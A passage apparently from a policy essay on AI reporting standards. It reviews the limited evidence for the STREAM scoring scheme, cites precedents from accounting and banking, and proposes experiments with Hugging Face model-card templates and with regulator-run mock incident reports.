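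The evidence for STREAM concerns whether people can use it. Five people scored two model reports with a near-final version, and McCaslin and colleagues then clarified the wording. Reed and colleagues later showed that outsiders could apply it to three company reports. But all three came out before STREAM existed, so the scores can't show whether it makes reporting better.

Priority orders, compulsory "unknown" boxes and regular reviews of "other" have precedents in accounting or banking. These precedents show that large organisations can run such systems, but not how much vagueness the rules prevent. The four separate answers, the redaction label and the list of key facts for AI incidents are proposals based on the cases and partial precedents.

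Some of these rules would be easy to test. Hugging Face could give half of its new model pages the current template and the other half a version with "not tested" as an option under risks, then compare how many developers wrote something specific. With so many new models, even a small difference would be detectable. Incident reports are too rare for that, but a regulator could invent ten incidents, ask staff at several companies to file each one on the old and new forms, and count how often they chose the same category. It could then give the completed forms to people who had not seen the incidents and check whether they could tell what had happened.
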